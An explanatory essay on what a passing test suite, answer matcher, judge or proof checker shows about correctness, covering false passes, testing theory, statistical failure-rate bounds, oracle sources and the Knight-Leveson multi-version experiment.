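# What a passing test suite or verifier says about correctness

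## What does it mean for a checker to pass something?

A checker is anything that returns pass or fail on a piece of work. Software developers run test suites, which call a program with chosen inputs and check the output. Companies that build AI systems grade a model's answers against an answer key or have a second model judge them. Mathematicians can submit a formal proof to a proof checker, a program that verifies every step against the rules of a logic. People then act on the verdict by shipping the code, publishing the benchmark score, rewarding the model in training or believing the theorem. In each case they want the work to be right, but they know only that it satisfied the checker.

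In everyday talk about testing, people conflate four things. The *intended property* is what people want to be true of the work, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *specification* is a written statement of that property, and it may be incomplete or wrong. The *checker* is whatever returns the verdict. A *pass* is the event of a particular checker accepting a particular piece of work on a particular occasion. Part of the intended property can be lost at each step, as someone writes the specification from an idea of what users need, someone else (often) writes the tests from the specification, and a machine runs the tests.

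Testers use the word *oracle* for the source of the expected result together with the rule that compares the actual result with it. If a test calls an addition function with 2 and 3 and checks that the answer equals 5, the inputs are 2 and 3, the expected result is 5, and the oracle is the source of the 5 plus the check for equality. The 5 could come from a document, an older version of the program or an engineer's mental arithmetic. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms*, a reference list from an American body that certifies testers, defines an expected result as the behaviour predicted by the specification "or another source". It defines a test as failed if the actual result does not match the expected one, and neither definition requires the expected result to be right.

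The intended property is the hardest of the four to determine. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, build a formal theory of testing around an abstract, perfect notion of correctness, which they separate from the possibly flawed requirements in a document. They call this ideal the "specification", a word most engineers use for the document. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, similarly describe "ground truth" as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and they concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls a single ground-truth oracle an unreasonable assumption, because one engineer or user may disagree with another about what behaviour is correct. The paper still assumes agreement because its definitions need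 it. Calling a pass "wrong" requires the same assumption, so somebody has to decide whose intention counts.

### False passes and false rejections

Once someone has decided what property the work should have, the work either has it or lacks it, and the checker either accepts or rejects the work.

| | Checker returns pass | Checker returns fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Work has the intended property** | correct pass | false rejection |
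| **Work lacks the intended property** | false pass | correct rejection |

Baral and Offutt give a small example of both errors in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*. A program is supposed to hold the name Anita Borg, but the surname is misspelled "Borgg". A test that compares only the first name passes, which is a false pass. Another test compares the full name with the expected text "Anita", so it fails even if the surname is right, which is a false rejection. Overly exact comparisons also cause false rejections. Staats and colleagues describe an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, in a setting where 1.3334 is accurate enough.

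A checker can avoid all false rejections by accepting everything, or all false passes by rejecting everything, but either way it is useless. Staats and colleagues point out that a checker that accepts everything meets the only requirement for oracles in Gourlay's earlier formal framework.

The plain terms "false pass" and "false rejection" avoid words that the literature uses inconsistently. Staats and colleagues, like Barr and colleagues, call an oracle "sound" if a pass implies correct behaviour on the test, and "complete" if correct behaviour implies a pass. But in conformance testing, where engineers compare a system with a model of how it should behave, *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) calls a test suite "sound" if every conforming system passes, which is what Staats and colleagues mean by "complete". It calls a suite "complete" if, in addition, every non-conforming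 system fails at least one test. "False positive" is used inconsistently too. For Baral and Offutt, it means that a test marks wrong behaviour as correct; in *GAssert* (2021), which presents a tool for improving the checks inside programs, it means that a check fails when it should pass.

### A sorting function and its tests

Suppose a developer tests a function that should sort a list of numbers, smallest first. The developer runs it on [3,1,2], [5] and the empty list [], and checks that each output is in ascending order. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would pass all three tests, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order.

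The developer adds a check that the output is as long as the input. The empty-list function now fails on [3,1,2] and [5]. But a function that finds the smallest element and repeats it to fill the list returns [1,1,1], [5] and [], which all have the right length and are in ascending order. Baral and Offutt similarly mention that an order check on the result of sorting [5,3,4] accepts [3,3,3] and [0,0,0]. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, gives another program that would pass both checks, a loop that overwrites the list with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to its length, which produces the right answer on [3,1,2].

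So the developer also requires that the output contain exactly the elements of the input, each as many times as before. Together with ascending order, this matches the textbook definition of sorting. *What is a sorting function* quotes that definition from Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who define sorting as reordering the input so that no element is larger than the next. The comparison now rejects every incorrect output, at least for lists of numbers. But a function that drops duplicates before it sorts still passes, because none of the three inputs has a duplicate. It would fail on [2,2,1], where it would return [1,2].

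| Function | Output on [3,1,2] | Output on [5] | Output on [] | Order check | Order and length | Order and same elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | [] | [] | [] | pass | fail | fail |
| Repeats the smallest element | [1,1,1] | [5] | [] | pass | pass | fail |
| Writes 1, 2, 3, … up to the length | [1,2,3] | [1] | [] | pass | pass | fail |
| Drops duplicates, then sorts | [1,2,3] | [5] | [] | pass | pass | pass |
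| Sorts correctly | [1,2,3] | [5] | [] | pass | pass | pass |

The function that drops duplicates and the correct one give identical outputs on these inputs, so no comparison of those outputs could tell them apart. Staats and colleagues write *corr*(*p*, *s*) for "program *p* is correct with respect to *s*", where *s* is the ideal, and *corr*ₜ(*t*, *p*, *s*) for "*p* behaves correctly on test *t*". An oracle *o*(*t*, *p*) is true when *p* passes *t*. With the empty-list function and the order check, *o* is true on [3,1,2] but *corr*ₜ is false, so the verdict on that test is wrong. With the function that drops duplicates, *corr*ₜ is true on all three tests but *corr* is false, so the suite accepts a broken function even though its verdict on each test is accurate. The claim that a program is at least correct on the tests it has passed assumes that passing a test implies *corr*ₜ, and Staats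 and colleagues warn that in practice oracles rarely justify even that assumption.

Finally, suppose the users have an alphabetical staff list and sort it by department, expecting the names within each department to stay alphabetical. Programmers call a sort "stable" if it keeps records with equal keys (here, the same department) in their earlier order. The textbook rule does not require stability. A result that lists Cole before Adams in the sales department is still a reordering of the input, and its departments are still in ascending order. The unstable function would therefore pass even if a developer checked the textbook rule correctly on every possible list. To rule it out, someone has to know that the users want a stable sort and add that condition.

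### Four places where a false pass arises

The sorting example contains three of them, and the fourth has nothing to do with sorting. A false pass can come from:

1. a comparison weaker than the intended property;
2. inputs that do not expose the fault;
3. a specification that differs from the intention;
4. a grading set-up that reports a pass without having checked.

Weak comparisons let the empty list and the repeated smallest element through, and they also occur outside toy programs. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, describes an air traffic control simulator in which an aircraft had orders to circle over a fixed point. It flew a correctly shaped racetrack 8.5 nautical miles away from that point and never crossed it. The simulator's dedicated test suite for this manoeuvre passed throughout, because it checked only the order in which the aircraft flew the legs of the circuit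 and not its position.

Baral and Offutt also counted such cases in a small preliminary study, in which testers of varying experience wrote tests by hand. The program visibly went wrong in 93 of the tests, but 28 of those still passed because they did not check the part of the output that was wrong. Tests written by language models seem to have the same weakness. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, found that 38 reported weak or missing checks and only 11 reported checks so strict that they reject correct behaviour. These counts reflect what researchers chose to report, and the review cautions that the real frequencies may differ.

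A model of fault detection that Baral and Offutt use helps distinguish a weak comparison from unhelpful inputs. A test catches a fault only if it makes the program reach the faulty code, the code puts a wrong value into the program's internal state, the wrong value reaches the output, and the test checks that part of the output. The inputs are unhelpful if no wrong value reaches the output, and the comparison is weak if one does but the test doesn't check that part. On [3,1,2], the code that drops duplicates runs but has nothing to drop, so it never produces a wrong value.

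A specification that differs from the intention is harder to distinguish from a test that checks too little, because the difference depends on what someone wrote down. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* retells an example from the tester Doug Hoffman in which a program adds 2 and 2 and returns 4, but takes ten hours. If the specification contains a time limit, the test should have checked the running time and didn't. If it contains no time limit, the test matches the specification, but the specification omits something everyone obviously wanted. Hoffman thought that mistakes of this kind were unavoidable. The program might also fill up the memory, delete a file or send unauthorized email while computing the answer, and nobody can list every such possibility in advance.

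The best-documented case of a set-up that reports a pass without checking is the "rotten green" test (green is the usual colour for a pass). It contains a check that never runs and so cannot fail. Canedo reports that researchers find these tests by working out which checks a test could reach and recording which ones run. He contrasts them with the checks he studies, which do run but take their expected value from the code under test, so a fault can change both sides of the comparison together.

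The sorting test could easily pass without checking anything. If the developer writes the order check as a loop over neighbouring elements, the loop body never runs on an empty output, and the test passes. The same problem can occur in a script that reads the log of a test run and reports success unless it finds the word "failed". If the run crashes before the first test, or skips every test because a component is missing, the log doesn't contain that word and the script reports success.

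These problems are worth separating because fixing one does little for the others. Adding more inputs would never expose the empty-list function as long as the test checks only the order. Even the strictest comparison would not expose the function that drops duplicates if the test used only those three lists. Neither change would help the users who needed a stable sort, and no change to the tests would help if the script misreads the log.

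### Kinds of checker

A test suite runs the program on each input and applies an oracle to each result. Usually the suite passes if no test fails. It can check the program's behavior very precisely on the inputs it contains, but it doesn't check any others.

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a longer response, typically standardizes its format (by removing spaces, say, or turning a fraction into a decimal), and compares it with a stored answer. It does not check the working, so a bad derivation that reaches the right number passes. This is a false pass only if users want sound reasoning as well as the right number.

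A judge, which may be a language model or a person, reads the work and decides whether it passes, normally with some instructions about what to look for. A judge can consider things that no one knows how to program, such as whether an explanation is clear, but may pass the same work on one reading and fail it on the next. Barr and colleagues allow for this kind of uncertainty with a "probabilistic" oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Somebody must then choose the lowest score that passes.

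AI researchers often call any of these checkers a "verifier", particularly when its verdict serves as a reward in training. The word fits a proof checker much better than a test suite or a judge, which can't offer the certainty it suggests. A proof checker takes a formal statement and a proposed proof, and accepts the proof only if every step follows by a permitted rule. It doesn't need sample inputs. If the statement says that a function returns an ascending reordering of any list, a valid proof covers every list, including those with duplicates, so the function that drops duplicates has no valid proof. An unstable sort could still have a valid proof, because the statement doesn't require equal elements to stay in their original order.

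## What can a finite number of passing tests show?

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made the best-known remark about software testing, that it can show "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence". He drew this conclusion from a hardware example. His university owned a computer that could multiply two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such integers, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds per pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. A machine that does a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, but modern processors multiply 64-bit integers, and testing all 2¹²⁸ pairs at the same speed would take about 10²² years.

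Dijkstra's conclusion applies to someone who treats the multiplier as a black box, feeding in numbers and looking at the results without knowing what happens in between. People often leave out this condition when they quote him. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he described the alternative, which is to study the internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well".

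Most programs accept far too many inputs to try them all, and for these programs no finite set of tests can prove correctness by itself. For example, any finite set of tests for a correct sorting function leaves out some list, say [9,8,7]. If a developer adds a line that returns the empty list for that one input, the function is wrong but still passes every test. The same change can be made for any untested list, so infinitely many wrong programs agree with the correct one on every tested input.

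A developer who dismisses that line because nobody would write it by accident is relying on knowledge of how programmers go wrong, which the test results don't contain. Someone might also write it on purpose as a backdoor. Bougé's *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (1985) argues more generally that a finite number of observations supports a conclusion about infinitely many inputs only given a hypothesis adopted beforehand. One such hypothesis, which Bougé takes from the testing theorists Weyuker and Ostrand, is that the inputs can be divided into groups where, if a program handles one member correctly, it handles them all correctly. It's easy to get the groups wrong. A developer who puts all three-element lists together would conclude from [3,1,2] that [2,2,1] works too, but the function that drops duplicates fails on that list.

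If a program has few possible inputs, testing all of them can show the absence of bugs. A function of two yes-or-no values, for example, has only four. A newsletter essay, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, adds that even with infinitely many inputs, tests prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. That holds if the oracle is right and the program always does the same thing given the same input.

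### Tests whose success would imply correctness

Goodenough and Gerhart tried to say exactly when a successful test would prove a program correct, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). They looked at the rule by which a tester selects inputs, which they called a criterion. "Execute every statement at least once" is a criterion, and many different test sets satisfy it. They defined two properties that a criterion can have for a given program:

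- A criterion is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict, so that either every one of them succeeds or every one fails.
- A criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion fails.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, one successful test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. Validity means that if the program were wrong anywhere, some test set satisfying the criterion would fail. Reliability means that every such set would then fail, including the one that succeeded, which is a contradiction.

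But both properties depend on which faults the program has. Suppose a perfect oracle checks the output of two broken sorting functions, one that drops duplicates and one that fails only on lists of more than 1,000 elements.

| Criterion | Function that drops duplicates | Function that fails on long lists |
|---|---|---|
| Three lists, none with a duplicate | reliable, not valid | valid, not reliable |
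| Any three lists | valid, not reliable | valid, not reliable |
| At least one list with a duplicate | reliable and valid | valid, not reliable |
| At least one list that has a duplicate and more than 1,000 elements | reliable and valid | reliable and valid |

The last criterion works for both functions, but only because someone already knew what was wrong with them. It would no longer be reliable if a third function mishandled negative numbers.

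The table also illustrates a 1980 result by Weyuker and Ostrand. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, reports that they proved every criterion is reliable, valid or both for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, the program has a fault that no permitted test set can expose, so all the permitted test sets succeed and the criterion counts as reliable. Reliability alone is therefore worth little. If the program is correct, every criterion is both reliable and valid, even one that requires only a single trivial input, but the tester would have to know that the program is correct to know this.

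The theorem is true, but its conditions can be hard to establish. Bougé describes testing in this framework as a kind of proof with two parts: running the tests, which is a mechanical calculation, and showing that the criterion is reliable and valid, which takes an argument about the program. Nothing guarantees that this argument is easier than proving the program correct directly. Zhu and colleagues say that researchers mostly gave up looking for ideal criteria and turned to practical approximations, such as the share of statements that the tests execute. They add that the exact relationship between meeting any such criterion and being correct "remains unclear".

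### Why no general procedure can find the right tests

Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no mechanical procedure can find a finite, reliable set of tests for every program. He applied "reliable" to a set of tests instead of a criterion, and called a set reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. A finite reliable set always exists, because a single failing input is enough if the program is incorrect, and any set is enough if it is correct.

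For example, a program could check Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It takes a number *n* and returns 0 if the claim holds for every even number up to *n*, and 1 if it doesn't. If the specification requires the program to return 0 for every *n*, the program is correct exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. If a procedure could always find a reliable finite set of tests, anyone could settle the conjecture by running the program on the tests it found.

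That would be remarkable but not impossible. However, no procedure can find reliable tests for every program. The proof replaces the Goldbach check with a program that runs an arbitrary program *M* for *n* steps and returns 1 if *M* has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise. This new program returns 0 for every *n* exactly if *M* never stops, so a reliable set of tests for it would reveal whether *M* ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

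In *Two notions of correctness and their relation to testing*, Budd and Angluin (1982) connected finding sufficient tests with deciding whether two programs compute the same function. In their first notion of correctness, the specification is itself an executable program, so testing amounts to gathering evidence that two programs are equivalent (Bergadano and Gunetti 1996). A procedure that could find sufficient tests for any such pair would also let us decide equivalence, by running both programs on the tests and checking whether their outputs ever differ. But deciding equivalence is impossible in general, because one such pair is the program that runs *M* and a program that always returns 0.

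Their second notion, which compares the program with a known set of alternatives, is more promising. For each alternative, a computer can try inputs in turn until the two programs give different results. If an alternative is equivalent to the program, this search never ends, so the method also needs a way to recognise equivalent programs. One may exist if the set of programs is sufficiently restricted.

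The impossibility applies only to a single method that works for all programs. We may still be able to know that a particular program is correct, because a person can often see why a given loop works, or find a proof.

### What a pass rules out

A passing test rules out every program that would have failed it. An article in Communications of the ACM gives the example of an unknown function whose value at 6 is 34. That value rules out the square function, which would give 36, but it doesn't establish which of the remaining functions is correct. The article compares this with Karl Popper's view of science, in which no number of experiments can prove a theory but one can disprove it.

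How much a pass shows therefore depends on which wrong programs were possible before the test. If there are finitely many, a finite set of tests can eliminate them all by including, for each one, an input on which it gives a wrong answer. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the logarithm is base 2, a million candidates would need at most about 20 tests on average. Some sets of candidates need far more than the average. If a thousand candidates are each wrong on a different single input, eliminating them all takes at least a thousand tests.

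Finitely many tests can even eliminate infinitely many candidates. Suppose a developer knows that a program uses exact arithmetic to compute a polynomial of degree at most 2, *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, but doesn't know *a*, *b* and *c*. The program should return *x*². If it returns 0, 1 and 4 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2, it is correct for every *x*. This is because subtracting *x*² from the program's polynomial leaves a polynomial of degree at most 2 that is zero at all three inputs. A polynomial of that degree can be zero at no more than two points unless it is zero everywhere, so the program must compute *x*². In general, *n* + 1 different inputs are enough for a polynomial of degree at most *n*.

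The proof depends on knowing the degree. The polynomial *x*³ − 2*x*² + 2*x* also gives 0, 1 and 4 on those inputs, but at 3 it gives 15 instead of 9. The developer can't learn the degree from the three outputs, but might learn it from the code, for instance if the program only adds and multiplies and never multiplies more than two copies of *x* together. The proof then needs both the tests and the code, which is roughly the use of internal structure that Dijkstra recommended.

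*Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes* (Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux, 2000) similarly shows that, for classes of programs that call themselves in a fixed pattern, a finite set of inputs can distinguish every two different functions in the class. Mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them, also starts from a limited class of faults. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) infers correctness from finite data only for a program that is "not pathological".

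### The failure rate after N passes

Usually nobody can list all the faults a program might have. But a developer may care less about whether the program has any faults than about how often it fails in use, and passing tests can give an upper bound on that failure rate.

Let θ be the probability that the program fails on an input drawn at random from real use. The chance that it passes one such test is 1 − θ, and the chance that it passes *N* independent tests in a row is (1 − θ)^*N*. Now ask how large θ could be before a clean run becomes surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the limit is the value of θ that solves

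(1 − θ)^*N* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *N* · ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so

θ ≈ 3/*N*.

If a program passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 passes the bound is about 1%, because a program that fails on 1% of inputs would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 passes. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so a bound of 1% takes about 460 passes. The approximation is less accurate for short runs. After ten passes, the formula gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

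The 95% describes how often the method works. It doesn't mean that this particular program has a 95% chance of failing less than 1% of the time, because that chance also depends on what one believed about the program before testing it.

So far the calculation assumes that the oracle detects every failure. Suppose instead that it detects a failure only with probability *s*. A test now fails only if the program goes wrong and the oracle detects it, which has probability θ*s*. Putting θ*s* in place of θ in the same calculation gives θ*s* ≈ 3/*N*, or

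θ ≈ 3/(*N* · *s*).

| Passes in a row | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The hand-written tests in Baral and Offutt's small study caught about 70% of the visible failures. If *s* were 0.7, for example, the bound after 300 passes would rise from 1% to about 1.4%.

But it's risky to carry over a value of *s* from one program to another. The right *s* is an average over the failures that this particular program produces, which the tester doesn't know. An oracle might detect every crash but no wrong totals. If the program's only fault is computing wrong totals, then *s* is 0 and no number of passes bounds θ.

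### What the bound assumes

The formula assumes that the test inputs are random draws from real use. Zhu and colleagues call random testing "representative" if it samples inputs with the frequencies that occur in operation. Tests that a developer makes up rarely have this property. Suppose that one real list in five contains a duplicate. The function that drops duplicates then has θ = 0.2, and its chance of passing 300 representative tests is about 1 in 10²⁹. But if the developer writes 300 lists by hand and never repeats a number within a list, the function passes every test. The 1% bound would then be too low by a factor of 20, even with a perfect oracle.

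θ depends on both the program and how it is used, so it can also change while the program stays the same. If a program fails only on a kind of document that makes up 0.1% of one customer's files and 10% of another's, its failure rate is a hundred times higher for the second customer.

The draws must also be independent. A suite of 300 tests made of 30 documents in ten near-identical versions each may contain little more information than 30 tests, and 30 passes give a bound of about 10%. Independence can also fail, less obviously, if the program carries state over from one run to the next. A server that slowly fills its memory might crash after a week, and a tester who restarts it before every test would never see the crash.

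Finally, the bound assumes that nobody has fitted the program to the tests. The extreme case is a program that stores the 300 expected answers and looks them up, but ordinary debugging also violates the assumption. If test 212 fails and the developer fixes the fault, the 211 earlier passes came from an older version of the program, and a rerun on the same 300 inputs will succeed partly because the developer fixed the program to pass one of them. For the bound to apply, the new version needs 300 fresh inputs. Training a model against a fixed set of tests fits the program to the tests on a much larger scale.

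Developers can sometimes meet these conditions fairly well, for example by sampling logged requests that nobody used during development. A hand-written test suite meets almost none of them, so the number of tests in it doesn't translate into a failure rate, and dividing 3 by that number gives a meaningless result.

### Very high reliability

Some programs need failure rates far below 1 in 10,000. One reason, which Dijkstra gives, is that large programs have many parts. If each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability about *p*^*N*, which is about 37% for a thousand components at 99.9% each. Another is that some failures kill people. A common target for the most critical aircraft functions is one failure per billion hours.

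*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical testing can't show that software meets such targets in any practical amount of time. If the reasoning above is applied to hours of operation instead of separate tests, a bound of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

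Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to avoid this much testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate the trend in times between failures, which tend to lengthen as developers remove faults. Butler and Finelli found that these models would still need far too much testing to reach such low rates. The second way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine the outputs by vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they fail in the same hour only about once in 10¹⁰ hours, which is below the target rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. But the versions may share faults, because different teams can misread the same requirement or mishandle the same hard case. If one failure in a thousand is shared, the joint rate rises to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target. Showing directly that joint failures are rarer than 10⁻⁹ per hour takes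 the same 3 billion hours as before. Butler and Finelli therefore argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at these rates, and the experiments they discuss with separately written versions gave them further reason to doubt it.

Cheap computing has weakened one part of this argument. Ten thousand machines that each simulate flight at a hundred times real speed would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. However, the resulting bound would apply only to simulated flights. To apply it to real ones, someone would have to show that the simulator includes every dangerous situation that occurs as often as once in a billion hours, and the engineers who built it may never have seen such a situation.

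## Where do expected answers come from, and what does each source miss?

The bound θ ≈ 3/(*N* · *s*) depends on *s*, the chance that the oracle detects a failure, and *s* depends on where the expected answers come from. A tester can check a program's answer to 2 + 3 by hand. But if a program finds the shortest route between two junctions in a large road network, nobody can check its answer by listing every possible route, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

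Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work Howden published in 1978. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described an extreme case, programs written "in order to determine the answer in the first place". But she also pointed out that a tester who doesn't know the right answer can often still recognise a wrong one. DevelopSense, a website about software testing, illustrates this with a cosine program that returns 4.2, which is wrong for any angle because no cosine is larger than 1.

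Barr and colleagues sort the sources of expected answers into four classes:

- *Specified* oracles come from a formal statement of what the program should do.
- *Derived* oracles come from other material, such as an earlier version of the program, a second implementation or the program's own results on related inputs.
- *Implicit* oracles look for behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash.
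- *Human* oracles are people who look at the output and decide.

"The Oracle Problem in Software Testing" covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with specified oracles, which take expected answers from a formal specification, and only 56 dealt with how to cope without an automated oracle. Yet most testers in industry had no formal specification and had to check results by hand.

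### Specifications and assertions

DAISTS, one of the earliest tools for testing a program against a formal specification, used equations. For a stack, where the last item added is the first to come off, one equation requires that adding an item and then removing the top item gives back the original stack, unless the stack was already full. DAISTS evaluated both sides of the equation on the test inputs and compared the results. If they differed, either the program or the equation was wrong.

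An equation misses any error that doesn't affect whether it holds. For example, one equation requires that adding an item to a stack and then removing the top item gives back the original stack. A program that stores a zero instead of the item still satisfies it. Catching this error takes another equation, which requires the top item to be the one just added.

An assertion is a smaller piece of specification, a condition that a developer places in the code and that the program checks whenever it reaches that point. A banking program could assert after every transfer that no balance is negative. That would catch an overdraft, but not a payment to the wrong account.

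Barr and colleagues add that formal specifications leave out detail, so someone must decide how an abstract result corresponds to the program's actual output. The missing detail can also make a correct program fail. For example, a model of an embedded system, such as a car's controller, may specify that a signal arrives at a certain moment, so a harmless delay counts as a failure. Specifications also go out of date quickly as the program changes.

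### Saved outputs and crashes

If there is no specification, a developer can save the outputs of a version that seems to work and compare later versions with them. This method, called regression testing, detects changes in behaviour, whether or not the old behaviour was right. Suppose a payroll program rounds every payment down when it should round to the nearest cent. The saved outputs contain the same error, so later versions that keep it pass, and a version that corrects the rounding fails.

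Implicit oracles don't need expected answers because they check for crashes, memory leaks and deadlocks (parts of a program waiting for each other forever), which are faults in almost any program. A tester can therefore run a program on millions of random or malformed inputs, a method called fuzzing, and look only for crashes. But a program can return wrong answers without ever crashing. None of the broken sorting functions in the first example crashes on any list.

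### Relations between runs

A tester can also compare several runs of the same program. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) define a metamorphic relation as a property that a correct program must satisfy across several inputs and their outputs. For example, if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A. A tester can run the program in both directions and compare the lengths without knowing the correct length. If they differ, the program is wrong, but it may still be wrong if they match, for instance because it adds a kilometre to every route.

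The sine function satisfies sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* for every *x*. To test a program that should compute sine, a tester runs it on an input such as 0.5 and on π − 0.5 ≈ 2.642, then checks that the two outputs are equal up to rounding.

| What the program computes | Output at 0.5 | Output at 2.642 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin *x* | 0.479 | 0.479 | holds |
| *x* − *x*³/6 | 0.479 | −0.431 | violated |
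| −sin *x* | −0.479 | −0.479 | holds |
| 4*x*(π − *x*)/π² | 0.535 | 0.535 | holds |

The common approximation *x* − *x*³/6 is accurate only near 0. Checking the relation exposes this error, even though the output at 0.5 is right to three decimals. However, −sin *x* has the wrong sign and still satisfies the relation for every *x*, because both sides change sign together, so testing more inputs wouldn't expose the error. Checking the relation sin(−*x*) = −sin *x* wouldn't either, because −sin *x* also satisfies it, but checking a single known value, sin(π/2) = 1, does. The formula in the last row gives the right value at π/2 but violates sin(−*x*) = −sin *x*. A tester therefore needs both relations and known values, chosen to catch different errors.

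Testing with these relations has found many real faults. Chen and colleagues report that metamorphic testing found new faults in three of the seven programs in the Siemens suite, which testing researchers had studied for twenty years. Another team used one simple relation to find over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers. The relation was that deleting code a program never runs on a given input should not change what the compiled program does on that input.

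### A second implementation

In differential testing, a tester runs two programs that should do the same thing and looks for inputs on which they disagree. In an example from the newsletter Computer Things, a developer who has written a fast multiplication algorithm can run it on random pairs of numbers and compare the results with ordinary multiplication, so nobody has to work out the answers. Any disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong.

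Comparing two programs' outputs misses a failure if both give the same wrong answer, which would be very rare if their failures were independent. Some engineers therefore proposed writing safety-critical software twice, running both versions on a very large number of inputs, and accepting every output on which they agreed. John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that separately written programs fail independently, and in 1986 they published a test of this assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

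For an experiment, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program separately from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and to report 240 intermediate true-or-false results along with the decision. A version entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random inputs, and each version got a different 200 so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

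Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, on one million random inputs each. They counted a failure if a version crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier project.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on an input is

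*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The chance that at least two versions fail on the same input is 1 minus *P*₀ minus the chance that exactly one fails. With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 126 such inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

The overlap was far greater for some pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs altogether, so if the failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3. Suppose a tester had used version 20 to check version 8. If the two gave the same wrong results on those 323 inputs, the comparison would have missed all of version 8's failures, so *s* would have been 0. The tester would still have seen 613 disagreements, all on inputs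 where version 8 was right.

Knight and Leveson counted joint failures whether or not the wrong results matched, so their counts are an upper limit on how many failures a comparison of results would have missed.

About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on the programmers' grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification. In a questionnaire, the programmers mostly agreed on which parts of the problem were difficult, which may explain why they went wrong on the same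 inputs.

Other faults were unique to one version. For example, one function set no return value in one case, so it returned whatever was in memory, and that version failed 607 times. Comparing outputs with a second implementation is a good way to catch this kind of mistake.

### Replies to the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method of running several versions and taking a vote, and from his former students at UCLA. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after the experiment first appeared.

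The critics argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had also examined 20 versions from a process much closer to UCLA's and rejected independence too. I think this is a strong answer because it replaces speculation about a better process with data from one.

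They also pointed to an experiment at UCLA that found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that this experiment did not test whether failures were independent. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and some joint failures in their own programs came from faults in unrelated parts of the code. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers little room to differ.

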